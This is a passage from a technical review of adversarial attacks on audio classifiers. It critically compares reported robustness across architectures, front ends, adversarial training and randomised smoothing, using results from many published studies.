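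Gong and Poellabauer used large perturbations. They scaled their audio from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.02 equals 0.04 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, that is an SNR of about 8 dB, compared with around 50 dB for the stronger attacks in the five-model study. Ten listeners judged all the adversarial examples to be natural speech, but they said the same of clips with an equal amount of white noise, so speech they called natural could still contain audible noise. Gong and Poellabauer did not report how often white noise alone fooled the two networks. At 8 dB, noise alone might account for some of the errors, and perhaps for WaveRNN's sudden jump.

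LSTM layers did not stop attacks in later work. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, attacked emotion classifiers that combine convolutions with an LSTM, and every attack they tried significantly reduced performance.

### One perturbation for all of AudioSet

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition Through the Lens of Adversary*, compared architectures on a much larger scale, using AudioSet's two million clips. They trained a ResNet (a residual convolutional network), a CRNN and a convolutional network followed by two self-attention blocks. For each model, they computed a single universal perturbation from the training set and added it to every test clip. The input was a mel spectrogram of 400 frames by 64 bands, and the perturbation had an L2 norm of at most 0.3.

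They measured performance by mean average precision (mAP), because an AudioSet clip can have several labels. For each class, they ranked all the test clips by the model's score. Average precision is high when the clips that contain the sound rank near the top. mAP is the mean over all classes, and a perfect model scores 1. They also reported AUC, the probability that a clip with the sound scores higher than a clip without it.

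| Model | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Relative drop | Clean AUC | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.352 | 0.214 | 39% | 0.966 | 0.873 |
| CRNN | 0.356 | 0.183 | 49% | 0.966 | 0.810 |
| Convolution and attention | 0.392 | 0.104 | 73% | 0.967 | 0.865 |

The ResNet and CRNN rows are averages over three training runs. The attention model's row comes from a separate experiment on the best single model, because Li and colleagues left its audio-only entry blank in their comparison of architectures.

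Measured by mAP, the convolutional network, a ResNet, was the most robust and the attention model the least. The paper suggests that ResNet's residual links might obscure its gradients, a form of gradient masking. This explanation is odd because residual links normally help gradients flow through a deep network, and the attention model, which lost the most, also has them in its attention blocks.

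The ranking also changes with the measure. By AUC, the attention model under attack was almost level with ResNet and well ahead of CRNN. On eight individual classes, with the norm limited to 0.1, the attention model scored higher than CRNN under attack on four, lower on three, and the same on one. Li and colleagues took this to show that the attention model was more robust, although in their conclusion they credit attention with greater accuracy, not greater robustness. They had picked classes on which the two models differed widely, and the attack reduced both models' scores to almost zero on most of them.

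The effect of the attacks varied far more between sounds than between architectures. At a norm of 0.1, the attention model's average precision fell from 0.865 to 0.002 for change ringing (a style of bell ringing), but only from 0.765 to 0.605 for speech, and it barely changed for a sine wave.

A more serious doubt concerns the attack itself. Li and colleagues also computed perturbations confined to part of the frequency range, with the same limit on the norm:

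| Mel bands | mAP, norm 0.1 | mAP, norm 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.262 | 0.104 |
| 0–20 | 0.192 | 0.077 |
| 20–40 | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| 40–64 | 0.266 | 0.121 |

A perturbation confined to the lowest bands reduced mAP to 0.192, while one free to use all bands reduced it only to 0.262. The unrestricted search probably stopped well short of the best perturbation, since it could have found the same low-band one. The attack maximises the loss on training clips and mAP measures ranking on test clips, so small exceptions are possible, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

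The step rule may be the cause. Li and colleagues describe taking $\epsilon/\alpha$ steps of length $\alpha$, or 30 steps of 0.01 for a limit of 0.3. The perturbation can reach the limit only if all 30 steps point in the same direction, which leaves no steps for adjusting it.

At a norm of 0.3, a better unrestricted attack on the attention model could have lowered mAP by at least another 0.027. The gap between ResNet and CRNN is only 0.031, so a better search could close or reverse it. The attention model's larger relative drop is harder to dismiss because a better attack would only increase it, though it might increase the other two models' drops even more.

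### The same comparison, reversed

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Neural Architectures for Audio Event Detection*, attacked four AudioSet models and found nearly the opposite order. One of the models was AST, the spectrogram transformer of Gong, Chung and Glass, which has no convolutional blocks. They used two attacks, both of which changed the log-mel spectrogram within a limit of 0.1.

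| Model | Parameters | Clean mAP | mAP, L-infinity attack | mAP, L2 attack | mAP, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 25.6 million | 0.382 | 0.011 (−97%) | 0.025 (−93%) | 0.165 |
| CRNN | 10.5 million | 0.406 | 0.082 (−80%) | 0.144 (−65%) | 0.049 |
| Convolution and attention | 12.1 million | 0.411 | 0.164 (−60%) | 0.117 (−72%) | 0.056 |
| AST | 87.9 million | 0.411 | 0.260 (−37%) | 0.263 (−36%) | 0.248 |

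ResNet went from being the most robust model to the least robust. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that attention models withstand every kind of noise better than convolutional models do, and that a network without a component for modelling time is hard to defend.

The paper's results should be treated with caution. An L2 norm of 0.1 means that no single cell can change by more than 0.1, so the L-infinity attack could make every perturbation that the L2 attack could. It could also make much larger ones, because changing all 25,600 cells by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 16. It should therefore have done at least as much damage to every model, but it did less to the model that combines convolution with attention, and about the same to AST. The paper describes the L-infinity attack as a single FGSM step, which would explain a poor result.

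The results with random noise suggest the same thing. Li, Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the spectrograms with a stated spread of 0.1, and it lowered mAP more than FGSM did on every model except ResNet. If 0.1 is the standard deviation, the noise had about the same energy as the FGSM perturbation. If it is the variance, the noise was about three times larger in amplitude. The L-infinity attack may therefore have worked properly only on ResNet, and the other three models may look robust because one gradient step was a poor way to find their weaknesses.

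AST's clean mAP matched the best of the other models, but its clean AUC was only 0.837, against 0.966 or more for the rest. Under the L2 attack its AUC fell to 0.706, below CRNN's 0.897. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could cast doubt on AST's robustness. AST was also by far the largest of the four models and had been pretrained on photographs. Without that pretraining, its clean mAP was 0.264.

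The two papers also set up the attack differently. The earlier paper maximised the average loss for a single shared perturbation. The later paper formulates the problem as a separate maximum for each recording, although it still uses the word "universal". It also took 20 steps of 0.01 for a limit of 0.1, twice as many as the earlier rule allows. Convolutional networks may be comparatively resistant to a shared perturbation and weak against individual ones, but neither paper tests this.

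A third paper from the group shows how much such details matter. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) attacked an audio-only model, apparently another mixture of convolution and attention, with an L2 limit of 0.1. The model's mAP fell by 52%, from 0.383 to 0.183. Under the same nominal limit, mAP fell by 33% for a model of this general type in the 2020 paper and by 72% in the 2022 architecture study. That spread is as wide as many of the differences the papers attribute to architecture.

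### Transformers in recent attack studies

*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) used the same gradient attacks on AST and on two mainly convolutional networks, CNN14 and ECAPA-TDNN. FGSM and PGD could change each audio sample by up to 0.01.

| Model | Task | Clean accuracy | FGSM success | PGD success | Carlini-Wagner success |
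|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | Spoken commands | 98.4% | 8.9% | 45.7% | 77.6% |
| CNN14 | City sounds (UrbanSound8K) | 86.2% | 44.9% | 50.1% | 94.7% |
| CNN14 | Urban scenes | 76.7% | 84.0% | 92.2% | 99.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Speaker verification | 99.7% | 9.3% | 99.6% | 99.95% |

AST has the lowest success rate in every column, but this doesn't clearly support Li, Wang and colleagues, because each model had a different task and the task affects the success rate. PGD's success on CNN14 differs by 42 percentage points between the two tasks, and on city sounds it is only 4 points higher than on AST. FGSM was almost as ineffective against ECAPA-TDNN as against AST, so a low FGSM rate is not unique to transformers. Bhattacharya and colleagues also set PGD's step equal to its bound, which prevents fine adjustment. Their own attack, a trained network that alters a compressed version of the sound,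 fooled AST 96.6% of the time, but it has no comparable limit on the change to the waveform, so that figure does not measure the same kind of robustness.

Su and colleagues compared a CRNN with ATST-SED, a transformer-based model pretrained on unlabelled audio. Both models mark when each sound starts and stops, and the attacker tried to insert or delete a sound for three seconds. The Carlini-Wagner speech attack changed 91.3% of the frames in that stretch as intended for the CRNN, at an SNR of 13.0 dB, and 99.1% for the transformer, at 9.3 dB. Su and colleagues describe the CRNN as more robust and suggest that its way of aggregating models may be the reason.

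The transformer's higher rate came with perturbations about 1.5 times larger, so the comparison does not show which model is easier to fool. Su and colleagues' own attack allowed changes of up to 0.05 per sample on the transformer but only 0.02 on the CRNN, and the transformer again had a higher success rate and a lower SNR. FAAG, another method in the study, perturbs only part of the recording. It succeeded on 76.7% of frames for the CRNN at 19.4 dB but on only 50.9% for the transformer at 13.6 dB. The CRNN was easier to fool with this method even though its perturbations were smaller, which contradicts Su and colleagues' conclusion. There is firmer evidence that attacks on the CRNN disturbed more of the output outside the target. Carlini-Wagner changed 12.2% of that output for the CRNN and 3.6% for the transformer.

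Studies of deepfake detectors, which classify speech as genuine or synthetic, offer no clearer evidence that attention makes a model harder to attack. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, attacked twelve detectors and credited attention for the slight robustness of two spectrogram models, ABCCapsNet and CORE. But they describe CORE's distinctive part as a training loss that rewards consistent outputs, and two detectors that do use attention were not notably robust. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports success rates of 94% to 95% for PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks against AASIST, a detector built around graph attention.

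### Size, training and the choice of attack

Many speech classifiers now use a large pretrained encoder, often one trained on unlabelled recordings (self-supervised learning). Developers freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its outputs. In *TrustSER*, Feng, Hebbar and Narayanan (2023) did this with seven encoders for emotion recognition and attacked each with FGSM at an SNR of 45 dB. They counted only recordings that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack and averaged the results over four datasets.

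| Encoder | Type | Parameters | FGSM success |
|---|---|---|---|
| APC | Recurrent | 4.1 million | 88.2% |
| Whisper Tiny | Transformer | 8.2 million | 78.9% |
| Whisper Base | Transformer | 20.6 million | 73.2% |
| TERA | Transformer | 21.3 million | 70.7% |
| Whisper Small | Transformer | 88.2 million | 61.0% |
| WavLM Base+ | Transformer | 94.7 million | 57.9% |
| Wav2vec 2.0 Base | Transformer | 95.0 million | 53.9% |

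The only recurrent encoder, APC, was the easiest to fool, but it was also the smallest, and attack success falls with every increase in size. A linear fit of success rate against log size for the three Whisper models predicts a rate of about 85% for a transformer as small as APC. That leaves roughly three percentage points that could be due to recurrence. Feng and colleagues also attribute the pattern to size. Larger encoders may actually be more robust, or a single gradient step may be less accurate in a deeper network. For speech denoisers, Schwarzer and colleagues concluded that how well gradients flow through a model matters more than its size.

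APC also shows that an attack can get usable gradients through recurrent layers. A single FGSM step worked on most recordings, even though they could be up to six seconds long. The classifier on top averages over all time steps, so each one has a short path to the output. As Gong and Poellabauer describe it, their WaveRNN had no such path.

Stronger attacks defeat even the large encoders. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers built on the large versions of three self-supervised transformers, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM. They ran four 50-step attacks at an SNR of 30 dB, each from two starting points, and counted a recording as correct only if the classifier still labelled it correctly under all four.

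| Task | Clean accuracy, three encoders | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | 94.2–96.1% | 5.5–7.5% |
| Intent of a command | 94.1–97.0% | 2.7–4.6% |
| Speaker identity | 87.6–94.3% | 0.5–0.8% |
| Emotion | 67.5–71.2% | 0.8–1.3% |

Mousavi and colleagues do not rank the encoders, which differ in their training, and they tested no convolutional or recurrent classifiers. But they showed that robustness can change substantially without a change in architecture. They retrained Wav2Vec2 so that small perturbations changed its internal representations less, and they widened the classifier's margins. Keyword accuracy under attack rose from 5.5% to 67.4%, while clean accuracy fell by about three points.

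The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. In speech recognition, *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) finds that transformers are harder to attack than LSTM models with PGD but easier with Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner attack always made the transformers output the chosen sentence at an SNR of 30 dB or more, while the LSTM models needed more noise and still did not always produce it. The paper suggests that the Carlini-Wagner objective avoids optimisation problems that hinder PGD on some transformers, but it does not explain the contrast with LSTMs.

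## Do depth, layer connections or adversarial training change the result?

Adding layers or changing how they connect has had small, inconsistent effects on how easily attacks fool audio classifiers. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples paired with their correct labels, has had a clearer effect. In one comparison of six networks, attacks still succeeded after adversarial training but needed perturbations about twice as large. The widest gap between two architectures comes from the earliest study, whose networks differ in more than one way.

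### Single frames and two seconds of music

In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk and colleagues compared two networks that sort Latin music into ten genres. One has three fully connected hidden layers and takes a single frame as input, consisting of 513 frequency magnitudes from 46 milliseconds of sound. The other has two convolutional layers with pooling, then one fully connected layer, and takes 100 frames, or 2.35 seconds, as input. Both average their softmax outputs over the first 30 seconds of a track. Both had an accuracy of 0.63 on artists who were not in the training data.

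The attack follows the gradient on the spectrogram for up to 100 steps and applies the Griffin-Lim correction after each one. In the main comparison, its target was a probability of 0.5 for a wrong label, and the perturbation size was effectively unlimited.

| Network | Input | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1 frame | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
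| Convolutional | 100 frames | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |

The perturbations that fooled the convolutional network were 28 dB larger, or 26 times the amplitude relative to the music. A perturbation at 9.6 dB has a third of the music's amplitude. The averages cover only successful attacks, so they leave out the tracks on which attacks on the convolutional network failed.

Part of the gap may come from the attack, which does not search for the smallest perturbation. Each step is the gradient multiplied by 0.1 on both networks, so steep gradients produce large steps that can overshoot the nearest decision boundary. In the five-model study, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner fooled VGG13, a deeper convolutional network that also takes about two seconds of audio as input, at around 52 dB. The tasks and inputs differ, but convolution alone does not require perturbations as large as those in the music study.

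The two networks also differ in how much context they read, so the comparison cannot show whether convolution itself makes the difference. An attacker can perturb each of a track's roughly 1,300 frames almost independently against the single-frame network, but against the convolutional network the perturbation has to work on 100 frames at once. Pooling could also matter, because it keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood and ignores small changes to the others. Testing a fully connected network that reads 100 frames, or a convolutional one that reads a single frame, would help to separate these explanations. Kereliuk and colleagues tested neither and wrote that they were still studying the reasons. The number of inputs does not obviously explain the difference, because the convolutional network has 100 times as many and a linear model becomes easier to fool as inputs are added.

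### Accuracy and robustness on four kinds of spectrogram

Esmaeilpour and colleagues argued in their 2022 study that more accurate sound classifiers are easier to fool. Most of their evidence comes from ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, trained on UrbanSound8K, ESC-50 and ESC-10, a ten-class subset of ESC-50. They turned the recordings into four kinds of picture:

- a plain Fourier spectrogram
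- a mel spectrogram
- mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise the broad shape of the mel spectrum
- a wavelet spectrogram, which compares the sound with short wave packets of different lengths

They attacked these pictures with FGSM, DeepFool, two versions of BIM, Carlini-Wagner and a saliency-map attack that changes only the most influential cells. The results in the table are averages over the three datasets, using the most accurate setting for each representation on each dataset. The fooling rate is also averaged over the six attacks.

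| Representation | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Gradient computations, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 71.6% | 97.4% | 2,259 |
| Fourier | 87.3% | 97.3% | 2,568 |
| Mel | 86.3% | 96.1% | 2,696 |
| Wavelet | 88.8% | 93.4% | 4,488 |

The fooling rates are somewhat hard to interpret. Esmaeilpour and colleagues report them as "AUC scores" (area under a curve), but also describe them as the share of adversarial spectrograms that the network misclassifies. High rates are unsurprising because FGSM and BIM could increase the perturbation as far as necessary. The study does not report average perturbation sizes.

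The claimed trade-off does appear when only the settings of a representation change. The team varied the sampling rate for MFCCs and wavelets, and the length of the Fourier transform for the other two representations. In all 12 combinations of representation and dataset, the most accurate setting also had the highest average fooling rate. With MFCCs on UrbanSound8K, for example, accuracy was 71.3% and the fooling rate 97.5% at a sampling rate of 8 kHz, compared with 69.3% and 92.7% at 24 kHz.

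The link between higher accuracy and a higher fooling rate does not hold across representations. Wavelet spectrograms had both the highest accuracy and the lowest fooling rate on all three datasets, and they took the most gradient computations with Carlini-Wagner. High accuracy therefore does not by itself make a classifier easy to fool.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues offer two explanations for the trade-off but tested neither. The result may depend on how the attacker tunes each attack, or an accurate model may separate the classes more sharply, which would give the attacker a wider region to search for weak points.

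The networks took spectrograms as colour images, and switching to a different colour scale lowered both accuracy and fooling rates. For MFCCs on UrbanSound8K, the fooling rate was 61% with the new scale, far below any rate with the standard scale. This drop was larger than any difference between architectures in the same study.

### ResNet-18 against six other networks

The team then compared ResNet-18 with six other networks. ResNet-34 and ResNet-56 are deeper residual networks. AlexNet is an older chain of convolutional and fully connected layers, and GoogLeNet runs filters of several sizes in parallel. SB-CNN is a small convolutional network designed for city sounds, and the last model uses LSTM layers. Every number is the difference from ResNet-18.

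| Network | Accuracy (points) | Fooling rate (points) | Parameters | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | −2.8 | −3.1 | +51% | −43% |
| ResNet-56 | −1.9 | −4.3 | +50% | −28% |
| AlexNet | −8.2 | −12.1 | +61% | −31% |
| GoogLeNet | −6.6 | −8.6 | +40% | −21% |
| SB-CNN | −9.5 | −2.2 | −14% | −51% |
| LSTM | −2.3 | −1.2 | +36% | −31% |

Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness extends to these architectures. GoogLeNet fits this conclusion, and AlexNet fits it well, since it is much less accurate than ResNet-18 and the attacks fooled it much less often. But SB-CNN is the least accurate network, and the attacks fooled it almost as often as they fooled ResNet-18. Among the six networks in the table, the rank correlation between accuracy and fooling rate is only 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect trade-off.

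Depth has no clear effect either. Attacks fooled ResNet-18 more often than any of the other six networks, but they also needed the most gradient computations to do it. They fooled the two deeper ResNets slightly less often and with fewer computations. The number of computations does not rise or fall steadily with depth, since ResNet-34 took the fewest of the three ResNets.

Residual links do not explain the differences in fooling rate. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have no residual links, had the lowest rates, but SB-CNN also has none and had a higher rate than the two deeper ResNets. Dense connections gave no consistent advantage in the five-model study, where one DenseNet needed the smallest perturbations and the other needed the largest.

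The text of the 2022 study contradicts this table in two places. First, fooling rates are above 95% for all the models in the text, but the table puts AlexNet's rate 12.1 points below ResNet-18's, so it can be at most 87.9%, and GoogLeNet's can be at most 91.4%. The text may refer to the highest rate each network reached under any attack, while the table probably gives averages. Second, AlexNet has 61% fewer parameters than ResNet-18 according to the text, but 61% more in the table. The standard AlexNet is much larger than ResNet-18, so the table is more likely to have the direction right.

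Both statements appear in an earlier version of the study, *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2020). Its discussion of architectures covers only ResNets, GoogLeNet and AlexNet and cites no table. The team probably added the table later without revising the two statements.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the original recordings. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst perturbation within some limit:

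$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} J(x + r, y; w) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current weights $w$, and the outer minimum is a training step that makes the attack less effective. The attack has to run again as the weights change, so a 50-step attack would add about 50 gradient computations to each training step. Researchers often use a single FGSM step instead, but a network trained this way can learn to resist one-step attacks while staying weak against attacks that take many steps.

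Kereliuk and colleagues saw almost no benefit when they trained their two music networks on single-step adversarial examples. Accuracy under the full attack rose from 0.03 to 0.06 for the fully connected network and stayed at 0.21 for the convolutional one. Average SNRs changed by about 1 dB or less, while clean accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.55 and 0.56. They suggest that adversarial examples are so densely packed in a high-dimensional space that training on a few does not protect against the rest. The training examples may also have been too weak, since the single step often confused the network but rarely produced a confident wrong label, while the attack used for testing took up to 100 steps.

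### Six adversarially trained networks

Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, ran a much larger test on six networks. They tested each network in eight settings, combining two datasets (UrbanSound8K and ESC-50), two types of spectrogram (Fourier and wavelet), and the presence or absence of added features that track harmony. They used FGSM for adversarial training and tested with five white-box attacks and one black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

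The first test limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 3. Their spectrograms have 1568 × 768 cells, so if cell values run from 0 to 1, this limit allows a typical change of about 0.003 per cell. The second test had no size limit. The team increased each attack's budget until the fooling rate passed 90%, then divided the average perturbation size for the adversarially trained network by the size for the original:

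$$\epsilon_r = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{adversarially trained}}}{\epsilon_{\text{original}}}$$

The table averages their results over the eight settings.

| Network | Clean accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Fooling rate, norm ≤ 3 | Size ratio, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.2% | 18.5 | 51.2% | 1.99 |
| VGG-16 | 79.5% | 18.0 | 52.9% | 1.98 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.9% | 18.5 | 53.4% | 2.13 |
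| ResNet-56 | 80.4% | 18.6 | 54.2% | 2.22 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.0% | 20.0 | 54.6% | 1.85 |
| GoogLeNet | 79.2% | 16.0 | 56.3% | 1.79 |

With the size limit, AlexNet had the lowest fooling rate in all eight settings. Its rate was only 0.1 to 2.9 points below the next lowest, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. AlexNet also had the lowest fooling rate in the 2022 comparison, which used ordinary training. Both results come from the same laboratory and mostly the same recordings, so they are not fully independent. Neither study explains why AlexNet was harder to fool. Low accuracy is a poor explanation, because VGG-16 was the second most accurate network here and had the second-lowest fooling rate.

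Without the limit, every network failed. The ratios in individual settings range from 1.37 to 2.89, so adversarial training forced the attacker to use perturbations 2.7 to 9.2 dB larger. ResNet-56 had the highest ratio in four of the eight settings, which Alfonso Sallo and colleagues took as a sign of better robustness.

The ratio measures how much a network improved, so the network with the highest ratio is not necessarily the hardest to fool. Suppose training raises the perturbation needed to fool network A from 1 to 2, and network B from 3 to 4.2. A has the higher ratio, 2 against 1.4, but fooling B still takes a perturbation more than twice as large. Ranking the networks would require the original perturbation sizes, which the paper does not give.

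The cost in clean accuracy was high, from 7 to 29 points depending on the network and setting. The training method probably contributed to this. The usual formula mixes the losses on clean and adversarial examples:

$$J' = \alpha J(x, y) + (1 - \alpha) J(x', y)$$

Alfonso Sallo and colleagues describe adding adversarial examples to the original dataset, but they give the training loss as $J' = J(x', y)$. If they applied that formula literally, $\alpha$ was zero and the networks did not learn directly from clean spectrograms.

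### Bird calls recorded in the field

More recent work found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained two models on recordings of individual birds and tested them on seven sets of field recordings, where species overlap and the background is noisy. Both models extract features with ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, and each has about 88 million parameters. The first, ConvNeXt, has an ordinary linear output layer. The second, AudioProtoPNet, compares the features with learned examples of each species, called prototypes.

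The training method, adapted from TRADES-AWP, keeps the loss on clean recordings and adds a penalty when the model's output changes under perturbation. It also perturbs the model's weights during training. The version that worked best chose input perturbations with one FGSM step on the classification loss. Another version chose them to change the model's internal features as much as possible.

The attack used for testing was PGD with ten steps and one random start, applied to the log-mel spectrogram. It could change each cell by at most $\epsilon$, measured in standard deviations of the spectrogram values, where one standard deviation is about 13 units. If those units are decibels, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows each cell to change by 0.13 dB, or about 1.5% in amplitude.

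Heinrich and colleagues measured performance by mean average precision over the species. Under attack they give only a robustness score, defined from the clean precision $P$ and the attacked precision $P'$ as $\exp(1 - P/P')$ with a maximum of 1. Solving for the attacked precision gives

$$P' = \frac{P}{1 - \ln(\text{score})}$$

The attacked values below come from this formula. They are approximate, because the published scores are rounded averages over seven datasets.

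| Model and training | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.08 | below 0.07 |
| ConvNeXt, adversarial | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.12 | below 0.07 |
| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.08 | below 0.07 |
| AudioProtoPNet, adversarial | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.14 | below 0.07 |

At an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, adversarial training raised the share of precision that survived the attack from about 20% to 30% for ConvNeXt and from 22% to 35% for AudioProtoPNet. At 0.05 it no longer helped, even though the models were trained with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1. Training with a single FGSM step evidently did not protect either model against an attack of that size made in ten smaller steps.

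The benefit of adversarial training depended heavily on the type of attack. When PGD targeted the internal features instead of the output, AudioProtoPNet had a robustness score of 0.56 after adversarial training and 0.02 after ordinary training, at an $\epsilon$ of 0.05. When PGD targeted the output, both scores rounded to zero. Testing only the attack on features would have greatly overstated the protection from adversarial training.

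The higher clean precision is unusual, since adversarial training normally lowers accuracy. Heinrich and colleagues attribute the gain to the difference between training and test recordings. Recordings from the Amazon Basin had the largest estimated difference from the training data and also the largest gain, with AudioProtoPNet's precision rising from 0.25 to 0.32. Across the seven datasets, however, the rank correlation between that difference and the gain was only 0.43 for the better training method.

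Most of the gain probably came from parts of the method other than the adversarial inputs, such as perturbing the weights. Perturbations of 0.001 barely affect these models, yet ConvNeXt's precision on the dataset used to choose $\epsilon$ rose from 0.47 to 0.53 when it was trained with them. With the best value, 0.1, it rose only to 0.56. AudioProtoPNet's precision similarly went from 0.49 to 0.56 and then 0.59. The team did not test the other parts of the method separately.

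### Stronger training and guaranteed robustness

Other recent studies used stronger attacks during training or changed the training objective. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025) applied PGD-based adversarial training to a fully connected classifier. As the PGD attacks grew stronger, this classifier's accuracy declined only modestly, while that of a normally trained version fell rapidly. However, the adversarially trained classifier was only 59.0% accurate on clean test recordings. The paper treats robustness to PGD as robustness to every weaker gradient attack. That inference can fail under gradient masking, so a test with a different kind of attack would be useful.

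Clean accuracy does not have to fall so much. When Mousavi and colleagues retrained Wav2Vec2, its accuracy under attack improved greatly, and its clean accuracy fell by only about three points.

All these results depend on the attacks that the researchers tried. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a certain size. The classifier labels many copies of a recording, each with different Gaussian noise, and outputs the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

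$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Because $p$ comes from a finite sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high confidence, 99.9% in the study below.

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) applied randomized smoothing to a four-block convolutional network with a log-mel front end. They counted a recording as certified if the smoothed classifier labelled it correctly with a radius above zero.

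| Dataset | Noise σ | Certified recordings | Median guaranteed SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands | 0.0025 | 92.3% | 84.0 dB |
| Speech Commands | 0.02 | 92.1% | 65.9 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.0025 | 68.7% | 91.0 dB |
| ESC-50 | 0.02 | 65.5% | 72.9 dB |

A guarantee at a lower SNR is stronger, because it covers larger perturbations. The best guarantee for environmental sounds, at 72.9 dB, is still weak compared with the attacks in the five-model study, which mostly succeeded at around 50 dB. Perturbations at 50 dB have about 14 times the largest amplitude that the guarantee covers.

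The 7 dB gap between the two datasets comes entirely from clip length. The median radius is the same for both at each noise level, and Park and colleagues set every recording to the same RMS amplitude. But ESC-50 clips are five times as long, so the same L2 norm is spread over five times as many samples. The gap therefore does not mean that speech is easier to protect.

The same network could probably give stronger guarantees. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the formula cannot give a radius above 3.2 times $\sigma$, and the median radius equals that maximum at every noise level. The typical recording therefore kept its label in all 10,000 copies. Raising the noise eightfold lowered certified accuracy by only 0.2 points on Speech Commands and 3.2 points on ESC-50, so louder noise might extend the guarantee before accuracy falls sharply.

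## Are raw-waveform models harder to fool than spectrogram models?

The idea that raw-waveform models are harder to fool comes from one pair of networks. In the five-model study, perturbations had to be three to five times larger on dense-wav than on dense-mel, and Subramanian and colleagues suggested that raw-audio models might be more robust in general. Other studies give little support for this. Waveform networks differ from one another in robustness about as much as dense-wav differs from dense-mel, and hardly any studies compare waveform and spectrogram models fairly.

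### What the front end does to a small change

A log-mel front end makes some perturbations useless and others more powerful. It discards phase and fine frequency detail, so a change that leaves every mel energy the same cannot affect the label. For example, reversing the sign of every sample leaves the spectrogram unchanged. A waveform network lacks this built-in protection, although it may learn to ignore many of these changes.

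The logarithm helps the attacker by magnifying changes in quiet passages. The size of this effect depends on how the front end treats very small energies. For example, suppose a mel bin (one frequency band in one frame) contains a faint tone with an amplitude of 0.0001 and so an energy of $10^{-8}$. A perturbation with the same frequency, amplitude and phase quadruples the energy and raises its natural logarithm by 1.39. In a loud bin with an amplitude of 0.1, the same perturbation raises the logarithm by only 0.002, about 700 times less.

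In a completely silent bin, the logarithm would be minus infinity. Wang, Getreuer and colleagues (2016), in *Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting*, describe two common remedies. A clipped logarithm replaces any energy below a floor with the floor itself, and a stabilised logarithm adds a small offset to every energy. The choice of floor or offset strongly affects the quiet bin:

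| Compression | Change in the quiet bin | Change in the loud bin |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, clipped at $10^{-10}$ | 1.39 | 0.002 |
| Logarithm, with $10^{-6}$ added | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Logarithm, clipped at $10^{-6}$ | 0 | 0.002 |

The gradient is zero for bins below the floor, so it gives an attack no information about them, even though a larger perturbation could raise them above the floor. Real systems may set the floor too low to matter. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization for Whisper-Based Children's ASR* (2026) reports that the speech recogniser Whisper uses a floor of $10^{-10}$ and also clips anything more than 80 dB below the recording's peak. The quiet bin in the example is only 60 dB below the loud one, so it would keep its full sensitivity.

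Wang and colleagues had other complaints about the logarithm. It spends much of its range on near-silence, which carries little information, and it depends on loudness. Halving the volume lowers every log energy by 1.39, the same amount by which the perturbation raised the quiet bin. Their alternative, per-channel energy normalization (PCEN), divides each bin's energy $E$ by a running average $M$ of recent energy in the same band and then compresses the result with a root:

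$$\text{PCEN} = \left(\frac{E}{(\epsilon + M)^{\alpha}} + \delta\right)^{r} - \delta^{r}$$

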